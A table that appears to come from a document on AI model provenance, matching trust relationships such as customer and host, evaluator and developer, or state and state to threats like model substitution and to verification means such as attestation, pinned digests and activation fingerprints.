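| An operator distrusts its own deployment process | An accidental change of model | SVID with mutual TLS | A pinned digest that the loader checks, with adapters and reloading switched off |
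| An operator distrusts its administrators or cloud company | A deliberate change of model | SVID tied to a key in attested hardware | An attested program that can load only the enrolled model |
| A customer distrusts a reseller of a closed model | A cheaper model or copied prompts | The TLS certificate of the developer or a documented channel, used instead of the reseller | None beyond the contract, if the customer trusts the developer |
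| A customer distrusts the host of an open model | A rounded copy or an occasional substitute | The host's ordinary TLS certificate | Activation fingerprints and token probabilities, which the customer recomputes with its own copy |
| A customer distrusts the developer of a closed model | An undisclosed change of model | The developer's ordinary TLS certificate | Attestation or sampled proofs, with a reference that an outside evaluator confirms |
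| An evaluator distrusts a developer | A release that differs from the tested model | Evidence that the answers come from the production service | A commitment from the day of the test, checked against randomly chosen public answers |
| A regulator distrusts a manufacturer | An update outside the approved plan | A credential for each device | A digest in every release record, which the device checks when it loads the model |
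| A state distrusts another state | False declarations or hidden data centres | No single check is sufficient | Several independent layers, including outside measurements and human sources |
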